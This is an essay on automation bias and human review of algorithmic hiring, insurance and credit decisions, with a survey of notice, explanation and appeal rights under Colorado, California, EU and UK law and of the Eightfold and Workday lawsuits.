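People often accept automated advice even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations even though they thought the advice was poor or unimportant.

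The participants weren't recruiters who would have to work with the person they chose, and the competing candidates were similarly qualified, so they lost little by following the AI. A recruiter would presumably resist advice to hire someone obviously worse. But many real shortlists contain several people who could do the job, and a biased ranking can determine which of them is hired without the recruiter noticing anything odd.

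Published experiments on insurers' reviewers are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from doctors making diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Both groups received advice, so the experiment did not measure how well the doctors would have done without it.

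*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides numbers for the formula above. In the study, 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions but replaced 18% of the correct ones with wrong answers. Their review would therefore be more accurate than the software alone only if the software was wrong more than about 28% of the time. The least experienced radiologists corrected only 20% of the wrong suggestions, and the software would have to be wrong about half the time before their review helped.

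These studies deliberately gave people wrong suggestions, and people may behave differently at work. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people were better than the AI at the task. An insurer should therefore want to know how well its reviewers perform without the software before relying on them to correct it.

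Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates that recruiters found by searching a CV database with lists that an AI matching system produced. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender, and more deliberation led to fairer lists. However, these recruiters did their own searches rather than approving a list that software had already ranked. The comparison of gender balance also does not show which lists contained better candidates.

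### Do explanations help?

An obvious remedy is to show reviewers why the software reached its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure, sometimes with help from a model. Some of the models were deliberately biased and might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old. Half of the clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

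| | Change in clinicians' accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have revealed the model's bias, because they highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis. But they recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

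Explanations seem to work better when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much quicker than solving the maze. In a health claim, a link to the page where the doctor recorded six weeks of back pain would let a reviewer check the answer quickly, whereas a reviewer shown a chart in which "treatment history" contributed 31% of the score would have no way to tell whether that figure is right.

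### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a public policy scholar, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep discretion to override the software, and others require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that most research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight that any of these policies require.

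His second argument is about what happens when lawmakers assume that officials can catch an algorithm's errors. A government that might have rejected a flawed algorithm adopts it because an official will check each result. The official doesn't catch the errors, but the supplier and the people who bought the system can blame the official for them, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

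Green was writing about governments, but companies have the same incentive. An insurer criticized for its software can reply that its doctors make the final decisions. Even if this is true, a patient can't tell from it whether a doctor read the file.

The best empirical reply to Green is a study of a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused some risk scores to be shown incorrectly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike most participants in experiments, the workers had their own information from the call and the family's records. This suggests that people oversee software better when they have information it lacks. It doesn't refute Green, because one workplace can't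 outweigh a large body of research.

Another reply is that a person's involvement has value apart from the errors it corrects. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job seekers chose between hypothetical hiring processes with varying features. They were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human made the decision than if AI decided alone, a larger effect than that of a right to appeal, an opt-out or a bias audit. They slightly preferred a recruiter who decides after AI suggestions to one who decides after AI screening. But these preferences fit Green's warning, because applicants get reassurance instead of protection if the recruiter changes nothing.

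Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He doesn't conclude that governments should automate fully. Companies have no equivalent public approval process, but they could still be required to produce the evidence. His argument is strongest as a case for making whoever claims that a person is in control prove it.

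### What counts as a human decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. For a long time, companies could easily answer that an employee made the final decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. But a German court had already found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If the Court of Justice had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the bank couldn't explain the score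 and the agency wouldn't have counted as the decision-maker.

Under the ruling, how much a score influences a decision in practice matters more than who formally makes it. An employer that interviews only people above a supplier's cut-off would struggle to argue that the score is just advice. The court didn't say how heavily a decision must rely on the score, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when recruiters depart from the ranking one time in five.

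From 1 January 2027, California's new rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently. A company that meets all three is exempt from the rules' requirements, according to an article in the National Law Review. Companies therefore have a strong reason to say they meet the conditions.

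The recruiter who reads the top 20 of 400 CVs may meet all of these conditions for those 20 people. For the other 380 there was arguably no human involvement, since she never analysed anything about them. An employer that describes her as the decision-maker for the whole vacancy is relying on her review of those 20 CVs.

Colorado presumes the opposite. Its law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that under the rules adopted on 19 November, a score or ranking is presumed to have done so if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, expertise and authority. A manager who just hires the top name on the list can't show this, but one who interviews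 every candidate and reads their work samples probably can. The rules weren't yet final in early December, and a court order has paused enforcement.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to an October draft that presumed a system's output had influenced a decision if the reviewer had seen the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw rightly argued that this would penalise accurate tools, since a skilled reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons. The adopted version, as Staney quotes it, requires only that the reviewer saw the score. It no longer treats agreement as suspicious, but it covers more employers.

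Colorado also gives people a right to human review after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the reviewer to have authority and training, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft added that the reviewer must be safe from retaliation and, where feasible, should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did.

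Two weaknesses remain. First, the adopted rules say that AI may not assist in the review, but the statute's definition of the technology excludes tools that only summarise information for a person. A reviewer could apparently still rely on an AI summary that omits the crucial page, though the duty to consider primary evidence should limit the damage. Second, in an example from the August draft, a shop refuses someone a store card because her credit score is below its cut-off, and the reviewer only confirms that the software worked as intended. A review like that can find a glitch but would miss a badly chosen cut-off.

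### Reading override rates and review times

Companies often cite the share of outputs that staff override as proof that review is real. The reviewers in the first example made 750 overrides, a rate of 7.5%, and left 1,150 errors. Another team could make 750 overrides that fix 700 errors and replace 50 correct decisions with wrong ones, leaving only 350 errors. Both teams have the same override rate, so a regulator who saw only that figure couldn't tell them apart.

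The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If an audit finds 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases and staff overrode 1% of the outputs, they corrected at most 100 errors and left at least 900 uncorrected.

High agreement alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is deferring to the system. If a system and a reviewer each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree 82% of the time even if the reviewer never sees the system's output. Colorado's adopted rules count a decision that differs from the output as evidence that the output didn't influence it. That is reasonable evidence in a single case, but a company that rewarded staff for disagreeing with the system would encourage them to overturn correct decisions.

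Review times are better evidence of a bad review process than of a good one. A reviewer who closes a 60-page medical file after 40 seconds hasn't read it, but one who keeps it open for eight minutes may have read it or been doing something else. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. If 19 claims take ten seconds each and one takes 17 minutes, the average is about a minute.

A company that wants to know whether a score influences its reviewers can hide the score in a random sample of cases. If reviewers reject 30% of low-scoring candidates when the score is hidden and 60% when they can see it, the score is changing outcomes, even if a person makes the final decision. The test doesn't show whether those changes are improvements.

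To measure how often reviewers correct errors, a company can plant cases with known answers, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true correction rate is probably between 21% and 39%. The company should plant many more correct outputs than wrong ones. In the first example, review helped only if staff overturned fewer than 3.3% of correct decisions. If staff overturn 5% of 100 planted correct outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the company still can't tell whether review helps. With 1,000, the range narrows to between 3.6% and 6.4%, and the company would know that its reviewers were adding more errors than they corrected.

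## Notice, explanation and appeal under current law

A person who could see her own file would immediately notice a wrong date that a reviewer might miss. To get it corrected, she needs to know that software scored her, what data it used, and where to send a correction. Several laws now give people some of this information, but how much depends on where they live and the kind of decision.

### A rejected applicant in Colorado

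Suppose Dana applies for a job as a dispatcher in Denver in February 2027. The employer's software ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 CVs. Dana has six years' experience, but the software misreads a date, records only two years, and ranks her 260th.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The text passed by the Colorado General Assembly requires the employer to tell applicants in advance that it uses an automated system, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. After rejecting Dana, the employer has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. The employer must also explain her rights and tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the software used.

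The statute doesn't expressly require the employer to give its reasons. The Colorado Department of Law tried to fill this gap in its August draft of the rules, which would require the notice to state the principal reasons for the decision. An employer could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment, for example, but not just "internal standards". If the decision was based on a score, the notice would have to state the score and the data behind it. An employer that couldn't accurately explain the main reasons would be breaking the law.

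Dana can then ask for her data and correct factual errors, such as the two years of experience. She can't correct the score, because the statute excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction. Correcting the data doesn't oblige the employer to rank her again, so she also needs the human review described earlier, which the employer must offer only where commercially reasonable. An employer might argue that reviewing 380 rejections for one vacancy isn't reasonable, though probably only a few applicants would ask for a review.

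The timetable works poorly for job applicants. If the employer rejects Dana on 1 March, it can send the notice as late as 31 March. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, mentions a 45-day response period in the October draft, and a reply on that schedule would reach her in mid-May. The statute does not require the employer to keep the job open. A late correction is more useful to a rejected loan applicant, who can apply again.

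### Main factors or what would have changed the result

Suppose the software gives 5 points for each year of experience, half a point for each mark on a 100-mark test, and 10 points for a safety certificate. Dana's record shows two years of experience, 70 marks on the test and no certificate, so she scores 10 + 35 + 0 = 45. The twentieth applicant scores 62.

One way to explain the result is to list the main factors. For a simple score like this one, the effect of each item is

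points per unit × (Dana's value − the average applicant's value)

| | Average applicant | Dana's record | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 4 years | 2 years | −10 |
| Test | 60 marks | 70 marks | +5 |
| Certificate | 30% have one | None | −3 |

The employer could truthfully tell Dana that the main reasons were her length of experience and her lack of a certificate. If she paid for a certificate, her score would rise only to 55, still too low for the shortlist. Unless the notice gives the recorded figure of two years, she may assume that the other applicants had more than six.

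The alternative is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have produced a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a company can give one without revealing how its model works. The company would tell Dana that with six years' experience instead of two, she would have scored 65 and made the shortlist, and she would see immediately that something was wrong.

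Lists of factors also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the average shortlisted applicant has seven years' experience and a test mark of 76, and 90% of the shortlist have the certificate. Compared with this average, the effects are −25 for experience, −3 for the test and −9 for the certificate, so Dana's test mark changes from a strength to a weakness. Both calculations are correct. Companies with more complicated models often use Shapley values from game theory, which average an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added, but these also need a baseline.

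A decision usually has several counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to report. For example, Dana would also have made the shortlist with the certificate and 1.4 more years of experience. In a ranking, a counterfactual holds only for that vacancy, because next month's twentieth applicant might score 70. It can also be true but useless to the applicant, for instance if the only change that would have helped was an earlier date of birth, though that could be evidence of age discrimination.

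The two methods work best together. Dana needs her score, the score she had to beat, the recorded value of each main factor and where it came from, and at least one realistic change that would have altered the result. Finding out whether experience or a certificate makes someone a better dispatcher would still require the kind of testing described earlier.

Explanations are harder to trust when a language model grades a CV. It will produce fluent reasons for a mark of six out of ten, but they may not be why it gave that mark. The employer can check by changing one detail of the CV and asking for a new mark several times. If the model cites inexperience but adding four years of experience never changes the mark, inexperience wasn't the reason.

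### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

SB 26-189 replaced Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI, before that act took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* explains that the earlier law would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess the impact of their systems every year and run a risk management programme. The new law drops all of these duties. Companies may still be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, but SB 26-189 doesn't require them to look for discrimination before someone sues.

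The remaining rules apply only if a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Clerical uses don't count. Dana's ranking meets both conditions because it kept anyone from reading her CV. The decision must also concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services.

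The exemptions remove much of insurance and healthcare from that list. SB 26-189 treats an insurer as compliant in its insurance business if it is subject to the state's separate law on insurers' use of outside data and models. That separate law doesn't give a claimant the explanation that Dana gets, although SB 26-189 allows the insurance commissioner to write rules on notices. Organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, which include health insurers, are also largely exempt and need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. Both kinds of organisation must still follow SB 26-189 when they hire.

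The August draft nevertheless gave the example of a home insurance claim that software rejects because of the customer's past claims and predicted future ones. Its sample notice is clear and specific, but few insurers will have to send one like it.

The law also exempts marketing and fraud prevention. Companies have good reason not to tell a fraudster which detail exposed him. But an honest claimant whose file is held for investigation needs an explanation at least as much as Dana does. The insurer could tell the claimant which documents would resolve the investigation without revealing how the model works.

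Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Levi and Ghaemmaghami put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, so an employer that failed to notify 380 rejected applicants could in theory face $7.6 million if each missing notice counted separately. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

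### The xAI lawsuit

Enforcement may not begin on 1 January. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, and the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. The resulting court order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, also applies to any replacement law passed in the same session, including SB 26-189.

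Under the order, the attorney general may not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. If the order is still in force when the employer rejects Dana in March, the attorney general apparently can't punish the missing notice later. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The order doesn't repeal the law, so companies will still have to comply with it from January.

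Colorado also has an older privacy law that lets consumers opt out of some automated profiling in decisions about loans, housing and insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that SB 26-189 doesn't explain how the two laws interact. The privacy law generally excludes job applicants, so it wouldn't help Dana.

### California's stronger rights for fewer people

California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. They give people more rights but cover far fewer systems. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, Colorado's law can apply to a tool that only guides or assists a decision, while California's rules apply only if the tool substantially replaces human judgement, meaning that nobody who met the three conditions described earlier was involved. California's rules also cover only businesses above certain sizes, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, whereas Colorado's law has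 no minimum size and includes non-profits.

If the rules apply, the employer must give a Californian in Dana's position a detailed notice no later than when it collects her data. The notice must describe the information that affects the output, how the employer uses it, what part a person plays, and how the employer would decide if she opted out. Afterwards she can ask how the system processed her information, what it produced and how the employer used the result.

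The business must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. However, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the system does this without unlawful discrimination. Most employers would say their software meets these conditions. To check this, an applicant would need the kind of test results that companies can often keep private.

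It is uncertain whether California's rules would cover the 380 applicants whose CVs the recruiter never read. The ranking more clearly meets Colorado's test because it plainly affected the outcome.

### Europe and Britain

The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, described earlier, does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Anyone can also ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and have errors corrected, whether or not software made a decision. The company normally has a month to answer.

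People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the company had reached its result.

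The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. In Colorado, by contrast, a company may withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer that it has done so.

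The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Developers will have to manage risks, check their training data and document how the system works. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they use it. People seriously affected by a decision made using such a system will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, this right applies even when a human makes the decision, so an employer couldn't avoid it by having a recruiter approve the system's ranking.

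These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, so applicants probably can't make much use of it before then.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A British employer can reject Dana automatically without showing that automation was necessary, as long as she can challenge the result. This makes the appeal much more important than before, but few people appeal even when an insurer refuses to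 pay for their treatment.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

American job applicants may already have stronger rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, a supplier of hiring software, in a California state court. They argue that its 0-to-5 scores for how well a candidate matches a job are consumer reports under the act.

The act was written with credit bureaus in mind, but it also applies to companies that regularly gather or evaluate information about people and sell reports on them for use in hiring. Before obtaining such a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. If she disputes something in the report, the company that produced it must investigate, usually within 30 days.

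Dana would do much better under this system. She would see the mistaken figure of two years while the job was still open, before the employer made its final decision. She could also bring her own lawsuit and recover $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation, even if she couldn't prove a financial loss. A class action on those terms could ruin a supplier that scores millions of people.

The outcome may depend on where Eightfold gets its data. The plaintiffs allege that it collects information about candidates from outside sources such as social media, which would make it look like a background-check company. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates or its customers provide. If so, it can argue that it only supplies software that employers use to assess their own applicants. But that argument might not succeed, because the act refers to evaluating information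 as well as assembling it. An employer that builds its own ranking tool would probably be outside the act either way, because it isn't selling reports to others.

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance that algorithmic scores used in hiring can be consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025. The withdrawal didn't change the statute, which the courts will have to interpret for themselves.

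Colorado's draft rules let a company use one notice to meet both state and federal requirements. In one example, an employer uses software that relies on a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The employer can send the other 77 the notice required by the federal act, as long as it adds the information Colorado requires about the software and the applicants' rights.

### Which of the four decisions get an explanation

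The table compares how the main laws treat a retail offer, a flag on a motor claim, a refusal to pay for health treatment, and a ranking of job applicants. It covers only those laws' rules on automated decisions. The pricing and health insurance laws described earlier apply separately.

| | Retail offer | Motor claim flag | Health claim refusal | Hiring rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No; retail isn't on the list | Mostly no; exemptions for insurers and fraud prevention | Mostly no; health insurers are exempt | Yes, if it materially influences the decision |
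| California's rules | No; retail isn't on the list | No; insurance isn't on the list | Probably not; healthcare is listed but insurance isn't | Only if it substantially replaces human judgement |
| GDPR | Rarely; the effect is usually too small | Only if the flag in effect decides the claim | Yes, if the system in effect decides | Yes, if the rank in effect decides |
| UK, 2025 act | Rarely, for the same reason | Only without meaningful human involvement | Only without it, and with tighter limits on health data | Only without meaningful human involvement |
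| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No | No | Not for private insurers; it covers pricing and risk assessment | Yes |

Hiring is the only decision that all five laws can cover. Most of them do not cover an ordinary flag on an insurance claim, because they apply to decisions and an insurer can say that a flag only starts an inquiry. But a three-month delay may harm claimants as much as a refusal. In Europe, they could at least request their data and correct it.

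Retail offers get the least protection, which seems reasonable for a missed voucher but less so for a price that someone has no practical way to avoid. A price high enough to shut a person out altogether might count as a serious enough effect under the GDPR, but few shoppers could show that they had been shut out.

### Cost, timing and loopholes

Businesses have a good case for more time. The attorney general adopted Colorado's rules 43 days before the law takes effect, which is very little time for an employer to get documents from its suppliers, write notices and train reviewers. Crenshaw asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months from publication, and complained that the state had published no cost estimate for the rules. The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which doesn't bind the office later. Law360's *Colo.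 AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about the short deadline, and also about conflicts with existing laws. The court order has since given companies much of the delay they wanted, but they can't tell how long it will last.

The Chamber's objections to the content are more mixed. The October draft required companies to name each source of personal data, including data brokers, and to give people their final score on request. Crenshaw wanted companies to disclose only categories of sources, since large firms may be unable to trace data through several suppliers. That would be cheaper, but it could make the right to correction useless. If a broker had supplied Dana's wrong dates, she would need to know which one, or the same mistake would appear in her next application.

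Crenshaw also warned that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. In Dana's example, three applicants who compared their scores and records could calculate all three weights. This is a serious problem for fraud detection, which Colorado exempts. In hiring, the applicants would learn that the employer values experience, test results and a certificate, which the employer could reasonably have said in the advert. More complicated models are much harder to reconstruct from a few scores.

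Advocates object that too many companies can avoid the law. In July EPIC (2026) and two other groups asked the state to use its rules to close loopholes in the statute. At the October hearing Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. The attorney general can narrow some loopholes, for example by presuming that a score influenced a decision. But only the legislature can remove the exemptions it wrote for insurers and health organisations.

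The advocates' objections seem more serious in the long run. Companies can build most of a notice system once and reuse it, so the cost per decision should fall, and a longer transition would deal with many of their other objections. Neither change would help someone whose insurer is exempt, or an applicant who never receives a notice and can't sue over it. Letting individuals sue would make enforcement less dependent on 0.4 of a post, though it would also invite lawsuits over minor wording mistakes in notices. A compromise would allow suits only when a company sends no notice or refuses to correct its data.

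From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought under the law and how often it gave companies time to fix a violation. Few actions could mean that most companies comply or that nobody is checking. The office could find out which by applying for advertised jobs with test CVs and counting how many rejections include the required notice.

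## Who is liable when a supplier's system is used

From January, a rejected applicant in Colorado will be able to find out who developed the software that ranked her. She may learn that one company built a test that scores applicants, a second connected it to an application system and turned the scores into recommendations, and the employer read these and rejected her. Each company can try to shift responsibility, the employer by saying that it relied on experts and the other two by saying that the employer made the decision.

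American law is fairly clear that an employer remains responsible for discrimination when it hands its hiring to someone else. It is less clear whether an applicant can also sue the supplier, which may be the only company that knows how the software works. The main case on this question is *Mobley v. Workday*. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

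Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software and has been rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts two of these applications. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. He sent the other at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. His CV shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and approximate age.

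Mobley sued in February 2023 under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination. Workday denies the claims and says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that its customers control their own hiring. A tool that considers only qualifications can still produce unequal results, for the same reason that an insurer's model can produce them without using race.

Mobley's experience was a good enough reason to let the case against Workday proceed, but proving it will take data on many other applicants, because in a large enough group some people would be rejected 100 times by chance. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every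 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, someone who sent 100 would get no offers about once in 2,700 cases. But if 100,000 people each sent 100 applications, about 38 would get no offers. Workday says that Mobley and the people who joined him early on did get some interviews or offers, and that they weren't qualified for every job.

### Agent or spreadsheet

The federal laws cover employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was none of these, only a software vendor. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers. But she ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent, since Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to its software the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

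Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A filter that rejects applicants without a driving licence would presumably be treated like the spreadsheet if the employer wrote the rule, while a supplier's model that ranks applicants by its own criteria for a good match would count as taking part in the decision. Many products fall between these two cases, for instance when the employer lists the skills it wants and the model decides who has them.

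The judge also asked Workday about a hypothetical supplier that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the ruling. Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination failed because he hadn't alleged facts that showed intent, and knowing that a tool disadvantages a group isn't the same as intending it to.

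A ruling on 22 June 2026 expanded the supplier's potential liability under California law. Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. She also let applicants from other states use California's law, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Lin allowed a claim to proceed from a woman with asthma and a history of cancer, who alleges that software can treat signs such as medical leave as a proxy for illness.

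### Proving disparate impact

If the applicants don't claim intentional discrimination, their case depends on disparate impact. They must show that a protected group did significantly worse, identify a specific practice, and show that it caused the difference.

Suppose employers using a tool advance 400 of 1,000 younger applicants and 240 of 1,000 applicants aged 40 or over. The gap is 16 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.60, which easily satisfies the first step. Suppose also that similar employers without the tool advance 400 of 1,000 younger applicants and 300 of 1,000 older ones, a gap of 10 points. If the jobs and applicants are comparable, the tool accounts for only about 6 of the 16 points. The other 10 may reflect recruiters' preferences or differences between the applicants.

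If the applicants prove all three elements in a race or sex case, the defendant can still win by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, unless the defendant refused an equally useful but less harmful alternative. Under the federal age law, defendants need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Courts also disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that they can't. In March 2026 Lin held that they can. Bussing considers that decision unsurprising given decades of earlier cases (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could therefore still reject the age claim after it succeeds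 at trial.

### Can 15,000 people sue together?

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action under the age law. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The test at this stage is lenient, and the judge relies mostly on the plaintiffs' allegations. Approval only allows the plaintiffs to notify potential members, who must opt in to join.

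The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) includes an applicant in the collective if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened her application and the result wasn't a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected her automatically. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period. That figure counts applications rather than people, and it includes applications to employers that had switched the AI features off.

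The dispute now centres on three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job advert and the application, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy, while Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might want to reconsider. Spotlight and Fetch come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday tried to exclude applicants processed through HiredScore's features because it bought the company after the lawsuit began. Lin refused in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).

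The plaintiffs argue that one recommendation system disadvantaged all of them, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. In September 2026, they asked Judge Lin to certify a class action as well.

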